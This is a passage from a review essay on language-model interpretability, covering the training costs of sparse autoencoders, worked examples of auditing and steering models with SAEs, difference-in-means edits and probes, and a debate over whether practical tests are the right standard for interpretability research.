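Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs for *Gemma Scope*, using over 20 per cent as much computing as it took to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) puts this at about 15 per cent of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. The activations took up about 20 pebibytes of disk space, or roughly 20,000 one-terabyte drives.

Most of this cost came from covering every layer of two models. With eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,000 features could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds. Training it on 8 billion tokens would therefore take about

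8,000,000,000 / 4,096 × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds

or a little over 24 hours. This leaves out the cost of running the language model to produce the activations, which fill about 100 tebibytes for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B.

It also leaves out failed attempts and the search for good settings. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports computing time for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct an MLP's output from its input. Most single-layer runs took about 3 hours on one H200 GPU, but all the runs and searches on one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours.

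Researchers sometimes train on far less text. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares training methods using about 50 million tokens per SAE, an eightieth of the smallest amount used for Gemma Scope. That may be enough to compare methods, but the comparison doesn't show that the resulting features would be good enough for an audit.

Few people need to train their own sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a version fine-tuned for the corresponding chat model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, but six are base models without instruction training. Someone who wants to use those SAEs on a chat model should first check that the features respond to the same things in that model.

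Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page shows how to load an SAE with a few lines of code. The hardware needs are modest for this field. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used one 48-gigabyte GPU to run Gemma 2 9B with an SAE encoder for 131,000 features. The encoder took up about 0.9 gigabytes and the model about 18. For finding features linked to behavioural traits, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time.

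Most of the work in using a public SAE is labelling and testing its features. For most of the forums they studied, Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment, including the steering tests, within 24 hours on a single H100 server. For some forums, one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, was enough. But their method requires texts that people have already tagged, with at least 50 examples of each tag. Causal tests can take much longer than labelling. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports about 250 GPU-hours of work with public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, including about 240 for steering with clusters of features.

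### A product team that wants a fixed tone

A company that wants its customer-service assistant to sound warm and slightly formal should start with a system prompt. A prompt takes almost no effort to try, and in most comparisons prompting did the least damage for a given effect.

The team could test the prompt on 200 real customer messages, including angry ones, long conversations and requests to drop the formality. People should rate the tone, and someone who knows the product should check the facts. The team should also run the same messages without the prompt to check whether the change of tone introduces errors. Setting an acceptable failure rate beforehand helps. If the prompt fails on 10 of the 200 messages, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3 to 9 per cent, so an alternative that fails on 6 isn't clearly better.

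If the team has the weights, it should compare the prompt with a small LoRA fine-tune and with a vector trained on the model's output, such as a RePS vector. A plain difference-in-means vector is quicker to make but probably too weak to be the main alternative to the prompt. The team should test the methods on the same messages and measure how much relevance and accuracy drop at each strength.

The team should switch from a prompt to a steering vector if users can easily get the assistant to drop its tone, or if customers need a setting that increases the tone gradually. Vectors have done better than prompts on both counts, though not for every model or attribute. Combining a prompt with a vector is also worth trying. If the team has only a text interface, it can use a better prompt, any fine-tuning the provider offers, or another model. If the team only needs a fixed closing sentence, ordinary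 code can add it.

An SAE may still be useful for finding out why a model gave a faulty answer. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked features by how active they were on the faulty answer, found one for Chinese near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. The ranking alone is weak evidence that the feature caused the error, since a Chinese feature should be active on Chinese text anyway. The effect of suppressing it is better evidence, but this is a single example, with no comparison to a prompt that asks for English only.

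### An auditor who does not know what to look for

A probe or steering vector is of little use to an auditor who doesn't yet know which concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs have an advantage here. Most tests in which SAEs did badly started with a known concept, such as sycophancy, and measured how well a method could detect it or steer towards it. In the successful uses they describe, researchers were trying to discover unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

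They attribute the poor detection results to the SAE's reconstruction, which loses some of the information in an activation. A classifier trained on the SAE's features therefore has less information to use than one trained on the activation. They cite a study of 113 classification tasks in which the SAE classifier did not outperform classifiers trained on activations, even with scarce data or noisy labels. If nobody has named the concept, there are no labels to train a classifier on activations.

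Peng and colleagues' argument is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than against SAEs on known concepts. They focus on two successes, one from a study that Movva led. They don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they cite Arad and colleagues' work on steering as a sign of improvement.

Suppose an auditor wants to know what influences a model that scores job applications. A public SAE for that model is the best place to start. The auditor runs several thousand applications through the model and records how active each feature is on each application. The auditor then looks for features whose activity correlates with higher or lower scores and reads the passages where those features are most active, which might show that one of them responds to rowing, sailing and polo.

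If none of the 262,000 features had any real association with the score, about 262 would still pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance. Testing those again on a fresh set of applications at the same threshold would leave about 0.26 on average. The auditor should therefore set aside half the applications for this second test before looking at any features.

The auditor can check this by editing the applications. For each of 100 applications, the auditor adds a sentence about rowing to one copy and a sentence about running to another, then compares the scores. This tests the model's behaviour directly and needs no SAE. If the scores don't differ, the label is wrong or the feature only correlates with something else, such as expensive schools, which the auditor can test in the same way.

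A useful baseline is to have a language model read high- and low-scoring applications and suggest differences. If it finds the same concepts as the SAE, the SAE has added little, and the auditor could use the language model alone next time, which takes fewer resources. If a surviving concept is important enough to monitor permanently, the auditor can collect labelled examples and train a probe for it.

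An auditor who finds no dangerous mechanism with an SAE can't conclude that the model has none. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs often had features that were missing from a second SAE trained from a different random seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained from extra seeds for one combination of size and sparsity at four depths in each model, so an auditor can look for features that one SAE missed. The auditor can also use a Jacobian lens, even if nobody has released an SAE for the model. But Orgad and colleagues describe proving the absence of a dangerous mechanism as a largely unsolved problem, even for open models.

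### A researcher testing whether a concept causes an answer

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model recommends urgent care less often when the patient is a woman. The first step is to compare the model's answers on cases that are identical except for the patient's sex. If the model recommends urgent care in 60 per cent of the cases with a male patient and 45 per cent of those with a female patient, the patient's sex affects the answer. This comparison doesn't show how the model represents sex, or at which layer that representation matters.

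A difference in means is the natural first method for that, because the researcher already has matched pairs. If later layers respond to the difference, adding the mean difference to the activations should roughly reproduce their response. A prompt telling the model to ignore the patient's sex would mostly test how well the model follows instructions.

Let v be the direction from men's versions to women's, scaled to length 1. Suppose activations have an average projection onto v of 4 for women and 1 for men. For each woman's case, the researcher sets the projection to the men's average:

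x′ = x + (1 − x·v)·v

If an activation has a projection of 5, this subtracts 4v and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to v unchanged. Setting the value this way keeps the activation closer to the model's normal activations than adding a large multiple of v would.

If the edit raises urgent recommendations in the women's versions from 45 to 57 per cent, it closes 12 points of the 15-point gap between the two groups. The opposite edit should lower the rate for men. Random changes of the same length should have neither effect. Orgad and colleagues also call for checking that the direction explains the behaviour better than the alternatives, and that changing it leaves unrelated behaviour alone. Here, the edit shouldn't affect the recommended dose of a drug when that dose is the same for both sexes.

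If random changes also raise the rate to about 57 per cent, the researcher should drop the claim about v, because the model may recommend urgent care whenever something disturbs it. If the edit has no effect, v may be wrong, the edit may be at the wrong layer, or copies of the information at other tokens may make up for the change. The researcher should try neighbouring layers, edit more tokens and compare directions from other methods, such as a Jacobian lens or an SAE. The text experiment has already shown that the patient's sex matters, so a failed edit is evidence only against v.

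### Is control a fair test?

In the medical example, an edit is a fair test because the researcher claims that the direction causes the answer. Bhalla and colleagues go further and call intervention "a fundamental goal of interpretability". They worry that an explanation may look convincing but mislead the reader, and an edit can show that such an explanation is wrong. People also often want explanations so they can remove a bias or make a model safer, and an explanation that can't support an edit is of limited use for that purpose.

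Orgad and colleagues set a broader test, counting interpretability work as actionable if it informs a decision that someone would not otherwise have made and that serves a goal outside interpretability. They also ask how precisely the work specifies the action and how well the researchers have tested it. The action could be changing the model, but it could also be a doctor overriding an answer or a company sending a doubtful question to a different system. A probe that reliably flags wrong answers could therefore pass this test even if its direction had no effect on the output.

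They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not only with other interpretability methods. They don't expect every study to lead to immediate action. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives a related reason in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He argues that researchers fool themselves easily and can use an objective task to find out when they are wrong. Such a task also helps them avoid findings that are true but useless. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the interpretability team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for problems that nobody can test yet. Nanda still sees a place for research driven by curiosity.

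The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such tests will crowd out understanding. It argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then have to compete with methods that use the model without looking inside it, so only the work that wins this comparison will survive, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. This seems a fair worry when the test measures something the researchers weren't trying to do. It isn't a reason to drop testing, since wrong labels would then go unchallenged.

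Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, defends seeking explanations that have no immediate use. His main example is Galileo, who pointed a telescope at the sky when its practical use was spotting ships. Bau argues that neural networks give people a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart, and that questions about thinking and meaning deserve study for their own sake. When a reader objected that Galileo had been working on a definite question, not idly curious, Bau agreed and revised the post. The revised argument supports research on important questions, even impractical ones, more than it supports exploration for its own sake.

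Bau also gives two reasons that have more to do with use. The first is monitoring, because a model's output may differ from what it represents internally, and interpretability might reveal the difference. The second, which he considers the most important, is to increase human understanding. He points to work on teaching people things that AI systems have learned and no human knew. Orgad and colleagues describe a practical example in which concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero helped to teach grandmasters, without anyone having to steer the program.

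In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that deep causal theories of how models work eventually lead to new techniques and products. He compares doing without them to doing epidemiology without genetics. But he also urges researchers to study problems that matter instead of toy examples, so his view is closer to that of Orgad and colleagues than it may first appear.

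Much of this disagreement goes away once researchers say what their explanation is supposed to do. If they claim that a feature makes a model write about coffee, they should test that by editing the feature, whereas if they claim only that a probe can warn of a problem, they should test the warnings. For example, a service could use Galeone and colleagues' probe for invented places to warn users, even though steering with the difference in means backfired.

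Real questions probably seldom mention invented things, so even an accurate probe could give more false warnings than correct ones. The service would have to test the probe on a realistic mix of questions, including some with ordinary-looking names.
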